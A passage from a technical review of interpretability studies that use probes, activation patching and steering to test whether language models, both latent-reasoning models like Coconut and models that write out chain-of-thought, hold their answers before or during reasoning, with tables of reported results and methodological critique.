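To rule this out, Merin first compares the probe with one that receives only the individual digits, in a code that makes every function of a single digit available. A better score from the hidden state shows that the model has combined the digits in some way, but perhaps not by adding them. Merin therefore uses twin questions that differ only in whether they call for addition or subtraction. Let $D_+$ be how much more of the hidden states' remaining variance $a+b$ explains than $a-b$ on the addition questions, and $D_-$ the reverse on the subtraction questions.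 The test score is

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

A model that always favours sums has a higher $D_+$ and a correspondingly lower $D_-$, so this preference cancels out. The test requires both differences to be positive and $I$ to be at least 30 per cent of the share that the needed value explains. None of 420 simulated datasets in which the digits were mixed without the needed computation reached this threshold.

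Passing the operation test shows that a value is present, but not that the model uses it. In small transformers trained from scratch, the test was positive at every position where the value was readable, including positions where nothing used it. Merin therefore adds an intervention that replaces the value's component with one from a partner question, after removing any overlap with the copied digits. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers repeatedly, an unwritten intermediate sum passed the test. But replacing its component changed the answer in only 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for a random replacement, so it is unresolved whether the model uses the sum.

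Merin also re-examined the arithmetic puzzles of Kudo and colleagues, in which $a = k \pm b$ and $b$ has to be worked out first. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without writing out its reasoning, a probe at the last prompt token read $b$ with up to 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for always guessing the most common digit. Merin then looked for signs that the model carries $b$ forward from the equation for $b$ to the answer.

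The two puzzles in each pair for this test have the same answer but different digits, such as 1 + 5 and 2 + 4. If the model carries $b$ forward separately, moving it from the second puzzle to the first should produce 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither puzzle's answer. Merin replaced the hidden states in every layer at all five positions between $b$'s equation and the token before the answer. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 88 to 90 per cent when Merin replaced the states at one of the original digits.

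This is strong evidence that the model doesn't carry $b$ on its own through those positions. It doesn't rule out that the model holds the final answer early, because the two puzzles in each pair have the same final answer. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the partner's answer in about 8 per cent of cases. Most of this effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, so the model may hold a weak form of the answer there.

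### Patterns that appear without latent reasoning

Researchers have also used latent thoughts to explain patterns that other models show. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI on ProsQA and school arithmetic, and compared them with two controls. One control, the pause model, has filler tokens and no feedback loop, like Hao and colleagues' pause-token control. The other is a Coconut model whose training mixes in examples from other stages.

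They first repeated Hao and colleagues' measurement of what the model would write after each latent thought, which had suggested a breadth-first search. These are the percentages of puzzles in which an entity on the way to the target ranked first among the candidates at that depth, for models built on GPT-2:

| Thoughts or filler tokens | Coconut | Pause model | Mixed-stage Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
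| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

Coconut and the pause model become more certain and more accurate with depth, while the mixed-stage model becomes less accurate, even though it feeds its hidden states back and the pause model doesn't. The pattern therefore cannot be evidence for the feedback loop. The training stages are a more likely cause, since they teach both Coconut and the pause model to continue with the next remaining step. The comparison doesn't rule out a search, because the pause model could carry one out in its layers and filler positions.

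The arithmetic results are similar. Intermediate results could be decoded more often overall from the pause model's filler positions than from CODI's latent thoughts, which researchers had taken for a scratchpad because such results can be decoded from them. In every model, thoughts matched the corresponding written steps much less closely at later steps.

Aswal and colleagues' example readings also make the entity beliefs that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured harder to interpret. At each of Coconut's latent thoughts on ProsQA, the most probable token was the symbol that introduces the answer, not an entity. Rescaling the probabilities to include only entities would hide this. The low entropy that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found at latent positions may therefore have another explanation, since the hidden state could strongly predict that symbol and only weakly predict the entity keth.

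To test what affects the answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a puzzle and on a partner puzzle with a different answer. They then ran the partner puzzle again with some hidden states copied from the original. They measured how far this restored the original output:

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

KL measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from those in the original run, with or without the copied states. A score of 1 means copying fully restored the original output, and 0 means it had no effect.

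On ProsQA, restoring the question's hidden states largely restored the output, while restoring the latent thoughts had essentially no effect. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together had the strongest effect in the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, even though the question's hidden states still came from the partner problem. Latent thoughts can therefore outweigh the question on arithmetic, but apparently not on ProsQA.

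The ProsQA result is weakened by the choice of partner, which was just another puzzle from the dataset. If a latent thought contains "keth" but keth isn't a candidate in the partner puzzle, ignoring the thought is reasonable. Cheng and Zhang avoided this problem by transplanting thoughts between puzzles with exchanged endings, but they used small models trained from scratch, not the fine-tuned GPT-2.

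Aswal and colleagues also found the directions in each latent thought to which the training loss was most sensitive. For Coconut on ProsQA, about 12 of the 768 dimensions were enough to capture them. Removing these directions preserved accuracy, but amplifying them by large factors changed far more answers than amplifying random directions. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy, while removing random ones did not.

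They conclude that the influence of latent thoughts is a matter of degree, and that researchers should not classify thoughts as simply used or bypassed. For ProsQA, this conclusion rests mostly on amplifying the sensitive directions by factors of up to 100. These directions contain only 2.6 per cent of the thought's length, so a factor of 100 makes that part 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought. A random set of 12 dimensions would usually contain about 12 per cent, so the larger effect of amplifying the sensitive directions isn't just due to a larger change to the thought. But amplification shows only that latent thoughts can change an answer when a researcher forces them to, not that they determine it in normal use.

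### What removing the latent thoughts can show

Aswal and colleagues repeated the no-latent evaluation with their own GPT-2 models. The table gives accuracy with and without latent thoughts or filler tokens:

| Model | ProsQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

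The ProsQA result for Coconut agrees with the earlier ones, so it is well established that a model of this kind doesn't need its latent thoughts on ProsQA. It may still use them when they are present. A model could reach keth both from the question and through the thoughts, and removing either route would leave its accuracy unchanged. To detect the route through the thoughts, a researcher has to keep the thoughts and make them disagree with the question.

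A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous. As with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' two-layer model, the unfamiliar format, rather than lost information, may explain part of the fall.

Removing the latent thoughts can even raise the score, as it does for the mixed-stage model. This model's training includes examples with no latent thoughts and a full written solution, so without latent thoughts it probably writes out its reasoning instead. Its score in that case is 39.1 per cent, close to the 41.9 per cent of the model trained only on written chains. The two scores in that row therefore compare two ways of reasoning rather than isolating the effect of the latent thoughts.

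A better test keeps the format of the latent thoughts but removes their content. Aswal and colleagues replaced each thought with the average thought at that step across the training puzzles. The model still receives the usual number of vectors, but they contain nothing about the current puzzle. Coconut and CODI were largely unaffected on ProsQA. On arithmetic, the replacement caused a larger drop in the GPT-2 models than any other change the team made to the thoughts' components, so those models depend on the content of their thoughts, not just the extra positions.

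### An available answer may not be a settled one

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) distinguishes an answer that can be decoded from one the model has committed to. The study gave addition problems with two to six digits to three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved at successive stages of post-training.

Dalton trained linear probes to read whether a column receives a carry from the column to its right. At the last token of the prompt, the probes were 71.1 per cent accurate for the earliest version and 73.8 per cent for the final one. Always guessing the more common value would be 57.3 per cent accurate. But moving the hidden state along the probe's direction did not make the answer with the opposite carry any more likely than moving it along random directions did.

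Two stronger interventions also failed. The first learned which part of the hidden state to exchange between two problems. It produced the exact answer predicted by the opposite carry in 1.6 per cent of cases for the earliest version and 12.5 per cent for the final one. The second copied the hidden states of eight tokens at one layer and never produced that answer. Dalton rightly leaves open whether the models use carries, because the relevant information could be spread over more tokens and layers or have a form that these methods miss.

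Dalton measured commitment on 77 problems for which all three versions had written complete reasoning. He gave each version part of a written chain, asked for the answer immediately, and repeated this after each step. A version counts as committed from the first point after which all its answers are correct. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's stable match is similar, but it only requires the answers to be the same as the final one.

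The ranges cover the different combinations of problem length, the version that wrote the chain and the version that answered:

| Share of the chain supplied | Committed to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0–18.8% |
| 80% | 0–44.4% |
| 100% | 40.0–84.4% |

On problems where the models' written reasoning reached the correct answer, they could often give that answer before any reasoning. Their accuracy fell sharply after the first steps and recovered near the end. An answer available at the prompt may therefore not persist through the reasoning that follows.

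The interruptions may cause some of this drop. A model stopped halfway through a column calculation may give the partial result it was working on, even if it would have reached the right answer without the interruption. The definition also makes commitment appear later, since one later error cancels all earlier correct answers and a model that settles on a wrong answer never counts as committed. Dalton's probes read carries, so they do not directly show that the answer can be decoded when the model has not committed to it. Probes for the digits of the result did no better than guessing the most common digit.

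On ProsQA, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test already supports the view that Coconut commits to an answer early, but it doesn't show that the model uses the answer a probe reads at the opening marker.

### Combining a probe with an intervention

To show that the early answer is the one the model gives, a researcher could start with pairs of ProsQA puzzles like Cheng and Zhang's, which differ only in two swapped endings. Names with the same number of tokens would keep the positions aligned.

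The researcher would then train a linear probe on other puzzles and test whether it distinguishes keth from vost at the marker after the question. The test should include puzzles the model gets wrong, so that the model's answer sometimes differs from the correct one.

The next step is to copy hidden states from the partner puzzle, starting with those at the marker, and let the model recompute its latent thoughts. If the answer changes to the partner's, the model uses something in the marker's states. If it doesn't, the researcher should replace the states at the final sentence, the marker and all the latent thoughts together, leaving only those at the original statements unchanged. The model may hold its early answer at several positions, so changing one may not be enough.

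If copying whole states changes the answer, the cause could still be an intermediate entity or some other part of the puzzle, so the researcher should also swap only the component that the probe reads. If this swap changes the answer nearly as often as copying the whole state does, and random changes of the same size do not, the model takes its final answer from the early answer that the probe found. If the answer stays the same after the researcher replaces all the states beyond the statements, the model must be working it out again from the statements when it responds, without using the early answer.

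## Whether models that reason in words hold the answer before they start

There is evidence that Coconut, which reasons in latent thoughts, takes its answer from the question, and a model that writes out its reasoning could do the same. The written-chain model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained on ProsQA can't show whether this happens, because its training required it to predict the next entity just before writing it. Five studies of ordinary language models look for the answer itself, which may be a yes or no, a word, a digit or a multiple-choice option. Their results differ on whether the model has the answer before it writes the first step, largely because their tasks are very different.

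### Yes or no, before the first step

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, read a yes-or-no answer from the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a statement about the order of three objects fits the clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the last token was the colon.

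Their probe is a simple linear one. At each layer, they average the hidden states for the questions that the model went on to answer with yes, do the same for no, and take the difference:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

A new question gets a higher score the more closely its hidden state points in the direction of $w$. The labels are the model's own final answers, so the probe predicts what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The two options appear in random order, and each label records the meaning of the chosen option, not its letter, so the probe can't succeed by predicting A or B. The researchers score the probe by AUC (the AUROC described earlier), for which guessing gives 0.5.

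Cox and colleagues also tested whether the models needed their written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 correctly answered questions and replaced the reasoning with either an ellipsis or a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table shows the average accuracy across the five models, along with the lowest and highest values.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by ellipsis | Answers changed by false reasoning |
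|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Order of objects | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the anachronism and social acceptability tasks, the probe predicts the final answer almost perfectly before the model has written a word. Reasoning barely improves accuracy on these tasks, so we should expect the model to have an answer early.

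The probe does worst on questions about the order of objects. Cox and colleagues argue that the model must work out these answers as it writes, because reasoning helps most on this task. The results only partly support this explanation. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions, where the probe did much better. On the ordering task, the probe's AUC was highest for Gemma 2 9B, which also gained the most from reasoning (24 points), and lowest for Gemma 2 2B, which gained nothing.

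In the ellipsis test, two Qwen models never changed their answers to ordering questions when the reasoning was removed, even though the probe's AUC for those models was only about 0.7. A weak result from this probe, like one from the logit lens, therefore does not prove that the model needed the written steps.

### Pushing the model towards the other answer

To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of $w$ to the model's hidden states while it wrote, at the layer where the probe worked best. On questions the model had answered correctly, they pushed it towards the opposite answer and gradually raised the strength. For comparison, they pushed in random directions orthogonal to $w$, using vectors of the same length.

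They report that steering along $w$ often flipped the answer, and was more effective than steering along random directions for every model and task. The advantage was largest in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, mainly because random steering had less effect on these larger models. In the other models, random steering flipped a considerable share of answers, levelling off near 50 per cent, as would happen if the steering had disrupted the model so much that it chose between the two options at random.

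This shows that $w$ is related to the answer, but not that the model uses the answer it holds at the colon. The researchers changed every hidden state after the colon, but not the one at the colon itself. The changed states included those from which the model produces its final answer, so the push could have made "yes" more likely at that point. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the final answer.

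They argue from the content of the steered reasoning that steering changes more than the final answer. Sometimes the model invented a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated the facts correctly and then contradicted them. For example, it noted that limes are the cheapest fruit but concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. The invented facts suggest that steering affected the reasoning too. The contradictions are weaker evidence, since steering that changed only the final token would also produce them.

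Many of the steered answers were incoherent. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning, then checked how consistent its classifications were on a random sample of 200 cases. In the original classification, 108 of these contained both a false statement and a conclusion that didn't follow from what the model had written. Only 47 had a false statement with a conclusion that followed, and 40 had true statements with a conclusion that didn't. So general disruption probably explains more of the flips than the researchers allow.

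They repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering flipped hardly more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that this kind of training makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

### The answer word in the question

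In the MicroLens study, Zahedi and colleagues looked for the answer word itself, which is often an entity. They asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 questions it answered correctly. They counted an answer as readable early if the logit lens or the Jacobian lens ranked it first among all words at any layer of any token before the reasoning began.

One example asks for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. At the question mark, the Jacobian lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onward, before the model had written "Australia". The Opera House is in Sydney, so the lens wasn't just picking up the building's own city.

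Each type had 100 questions. Retrieval questions needed one fact, and multi-hop questions needed two, such as a celebrity's country of birth and that country's capital. Serial questions involved several deductions or changes of state described in the prompt. In ordering puzzles, the model had to arrange objects from clues. As a control, the researchers counted how often a plausible wrong answer ranked first.

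| Question type | Answered correctly | Right answer first, logit lens | Right answer first, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

Searching every layer of every token gives the right and wrong answers equally many chances to appear, so the difference between them is good evidence of an early answer in the first three types. In the ordering puzzles, the wrong answers did better than the right ones, probably because the question names all the objects and the researchers scored whichever wrong one ranked highest.

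The percentages cover only questions the model answered correctly. This matters most for the multi-hop questions, where it got 56 of 100 wrong. The right answer was readable early under the Jacobian lens for 43 per cent of the other 44, or about 19 questions. We don't know how often the model held a wrong answer early. The questions it got right may also be the ones whose answers it could recall most directly.

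The number of steps does not explain the pattern by itself, because serial questions take several steps but had readable answers more often than two-fact (multi-hop) questions. Serial questions state their facts in the prompt, while multi-hop questions require the model to recall both facts, and the second recall depends on the first. Some serial questions also have only a few possible answers, such as true or false.

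The result for ordering puzzles agrees with what Cox and colleagues found. Both studies took these puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, and both had their weakest results on them. One study asked for a yes or no and used a probe built from labelled examples, while the other asked for a name and used two lenses, so a quirk of either method is less likely to explain the weak results.

Zahedi and colleagues found in this experiment that the model often has the right word early, but they did not edit any hidden states, so they could not show that the later answer comes from that word. To test this, they propose swapping the word in the question's hidden states and checking whether the reasoning changes or only the final answer does.

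### A conclusion about arithmetic that changed

In the first version of the arithmetic study described earlier, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues concluded that models solve simple subproblems before they write out their reasoning and harder ones while they write it. In the version published in March 2026, Kudo and colleagues instead conclude that models have not derived an answer when they finish reading the problem, and calculate even the simple intermediate values as they write.

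These are the best accuracies that the probes in each version reached for Qwen2.5-7B at any point before the reasoning:

| Problem | Value read | Operations needed | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | B | 1 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| | A | 2 | 54.7% | 17.9% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | C | 1 | 99.8% | 50.6% |
| | B | 2 | 49.0% | 22.6% |
| | A | 3 | 25.1% | 18.1% |

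During the written reasoning, the probes read all of these values with at least 97 per cent accuracy in both versions.

The change most likely comes from a stricter test of the probes. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a single-digit result, so each appears about 90 times on average in 10,000 training problems. A probe could therefore learn that the hidden state for "2 + 3" goes with the label 5, even if the model had not done the addition. The published version prevents this by testing probes only on equations that were not in their training data.

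The new figures strongly support the conclusion about final answers. On the first problem in the table, the probes for five of the nine models predict A before the reasoning with exactly the same accuracy, 17.8 per cent. Such an exact match would be unlikely unless those probes had learned nothing and always guessed the same common digit. The highest accuracy for any model is 26.0 per cent.

Models seem to make some progress on the first step while they read the problem, so "not derived" is too strong for intermediate values that take one operation. The probes predicted B correctly in half of the problems with Qwen2.5-7B and in 67.4 per cent with Qwen2.5-32B, far more often than chance. Under Kudo and colleagues' 90 per cent threshold, a value that is partly available counts as missing.

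The format of the answer matters. In an additional experiment, the worked examples in the prompt gave the answer immediately, with no steps. Qwen2.5-7B still solved 77.8 per cent of the two-operation problems, but probes could read A in only 40.8 per cent of them before it began to write. The model must have finished many of the calculations while writing "A =", just before the digit.

That 40.8 per cent is also more than twice the 17.9 per cent for the same kind of problem when the examples contained full written reasoning. How far a model gets towards an answer before it starts writing therefore depends partly on how soon the prompt requires that answer.

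### What the written equations carry

Both versions also tested which hidden states affect the answer. In 2024, Kudo and colleagues took the states in the question that held the value of B and replaced them with states from a problem with a different B, such as "B = 2 + 4" instead of "B = 2 + 3". When the model then wrote its own reasoning, its final answer always changed. When the researchers supplied the original reasoning instead, its answer always matched that reasoning.

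For the published version, Kudo and colleagues replaced the hidden states of one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers, and supplied the rest of the reasoning. The final answer depended strongly on the written equations and very little on the question. When Qwen2.5-7B produced the 5 in "B = 5", it relied on the "B = 2 + 3" just before it in the reasoning, and replacing the hidden states of the same equation in the question had almost no effect. Later, in "A = 1 + 5", the 5 came from "B = 5" in the previous equation. The model evidently copied the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

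This is good evidence that a model uses written steps once it has them. It can't show whether an early value influences what the model writes, because the researchers supplied the steps, and they explicitly leave that question aside. The 2024 experiment, in which the model wrote freely, doesn't answer the question either, because the replaced states contained the digits 2 and 4 as well as their sum. The model could have copied the new equation into its reasoning and only then added the numbers.

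Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, studied school arithmetic word problems, whose answers can be numbers of any size, and also found little sign of early answers. When tested during generation, models committed to their final answer early in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. When models answered GSM8K problems from the question alone, Qwen 2.5-3B was right 6 per cent of the time, Phi-3-mini 16 per cent and Qwen 2.5-32B 30 per cent. A model that so rarely gives the right number without reasoning is unlikely to have it in usable form when it finishes reading the question.

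Garcia's main result concerns how models read existing reasoning. Researchers often corrupt part of a written solution to see whether the model relies on it. With Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of a correct solution lowered accuracy by 76 points, but by only 4 after Garcia removed the closing line "The answer is X". The large drop came mostly from corrupting the stated answer, not the calculations around it.

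A second experiment combined right or wrong reasoning with a right or wrong closing line. Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95 per cent of the time when the reasoning was wrong but the closing line was right, and only 40 per cent of the time when the reasoning was right but the closing line was wrong. In a separate test of correct reasoning with a wrong closing line, Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1 per cent of the time. So a small model may calculate step by step as it writes and still take its answer from the last line when it reads a finished solution.

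Corruption tests therefore can't show when a model first had its answer. Cox and colleagues avoided Garcia's problem by using false reasoning that implied the wrong answer without stating it. This reasoning still changed 52 to 78 per cent of the answers about anachronisms, even though the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly beforehand. A model can evidently change its answer to fit contrary text even when the earlier answer was clear in its hidden states.

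### Exam questions in large reasoning models

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions were multiple-choice, with options A to D. Most came from a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

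At successive points in the written reasoning, Boppana and colleagues predicted the model's final choice in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point. They used forced answering, which made the model choose an option at once. They also gave a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the text so far and had it identify which option, if any, the first model had settled on. If the probe can predict the final choice well before the text reveals it, they call the reasoning in between performative.

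Ordinary linear probes stayed near chance at every layer and position. Boppana and colleagues explain that a single token in a long text rarely encodes the current answer, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These worked well.

On MMLU, the attention probe and forced answering predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text reader could predict it only later. On GPQA-Diamond, both methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually, at about the same pace as the text reader. Boppana and colleagues divided the reasoning into twentieths and calculated the difference between how fast accuracy rose for the probe or forced answering and how fast it rose for the text reader. A difference near zero means that they improved at about the same rate.

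| Model | Questions | Probe compared with text | Forced answer compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easier and harder questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose figures for the harder questions are more than half of those for the easier ones. The measure also compares only rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed ahead of the text by a constant margin would score zero, even though the model's activations would have held more information about the answer than its text throughout.

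Neither method of finding early answers is conclusive by itself. An attention probe might work out part of the answer instead of only reading it from the model. Forced answering uses the model's own weights but gives the model a few more forward passes, which it might use to work out an answer it didn't yet have. The two methods agree despite their different weaknesses, so before its long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 very probably either had most of its MMLU answers or could produce them almost immediately.

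In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the model's final choice a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. One of these responses was to a question about the meaning of "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly changed.

In other responses, the reasoning changed the answer. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an option that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option. Across DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, moments of reconsideration, sudden realisation or backtracking were less than half as common per step in the consistently confident responses as in the rest. So these moments usually reflect real uncertainty,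 although Boppana and colleagues found that neither the probe nor the text consistently changed first.

The written reasoning also continues for some time after the answer has emerged, even on hard questions. If DeepSeek-R1 had stopped as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, it would have kept 97 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68 per cent fewer tokens. The answer emerges slowly on GPQA-Diamond, but stopping at 80 per cent confidence would still have kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and used half as many tokens.

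Boppana and colleagues ran the same MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the probe detected the answer earliest in the full DeepSeek-R1. A question that a large model answers from recall can thus require reasoning from a small one. The full model was also trained differently, so size may not be the only cause.

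### Difficulty, format and position

The five studies measured different things in different places:

| Study | What it reads | Where | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | yes or no | the last token before the reasoning | 2 |
| Zahedi and colleagues | the answer word, often an entity | any token before the reasoning | the whole vocabulary |
| Kudo and colleagues | the value of each variable | every token of the question and the reasoning | 10 |
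| Garcia | the final number | after the question alone, and during the reasoning | any number |
| Boppana and colleagues | the option letter | successive points in the reasoning | 4 |

Difficulty explains much of the disagreement, if difficulty means how well a particular model can answer without reasoning. On average, the models that Cox and colleagues tested did best without reasoning on anachronisms and social acceptability, where early answers were clearest. They did worst on ordering puzzles, where early answers were weakest. Large models had earlier answers than small ones on the same exam. Early answers were rare where models could rarely answer from the question alone, as in Garcia's arithmetic problems. But the link is imperfect, because the model in Kudo and colleagues' study often gave a correct immediate answer that no probe had been able to read a few tokens earlier.

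The form of the answer affects how easy it is to detect. When Cox and colleagues applied the output layer to their probe directions, the top words for anachronisms included general concepts such as "impossible". The model may therefore represent that something in the sentence can't be right, which is enough to predict yes or no. A general concept like this isn't enough to predict that A is 6 or that the capital is Canberra. Early detection is therefore easier with yes-or-no questions, but the format alone doesn't determine the result. Gemma's retrieval answers were readable as specific words, and ordering puzzles gave poor results in both formats.

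Option letters are also harder for a probe because "B" means something different in every question, so the model has to connect its answer to a letter before a probe can read the letter. This may be part of why linear probes failed on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, in addition to the explanation Boppana and colleagues give. Their linear probes also had to work at arbitrary points in a long text, whereas Cox and colleagues read one fixed token that plays the same role in every prompt. So linear probes failing on the large models doesn't conflict with their success on the smaller ones.

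ProsQA most resembles the ordering puzzles, because the question states all the facts and the model has to combine them. So an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning would probably not have the answer by the end of a ProsQA question. The fine-tuned Coconut did, but it was fine-tuned only on such puzzles, mostly with no written steps left to predict. By contrast, none of these five studies trained its models on the task it tested.

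The difference may therefore depend more on training than on whether a model reasons in words or vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2 model with three answering modes did better on ProsQA when it answered immediately than when it wrote out its steps, which supports this explanation.
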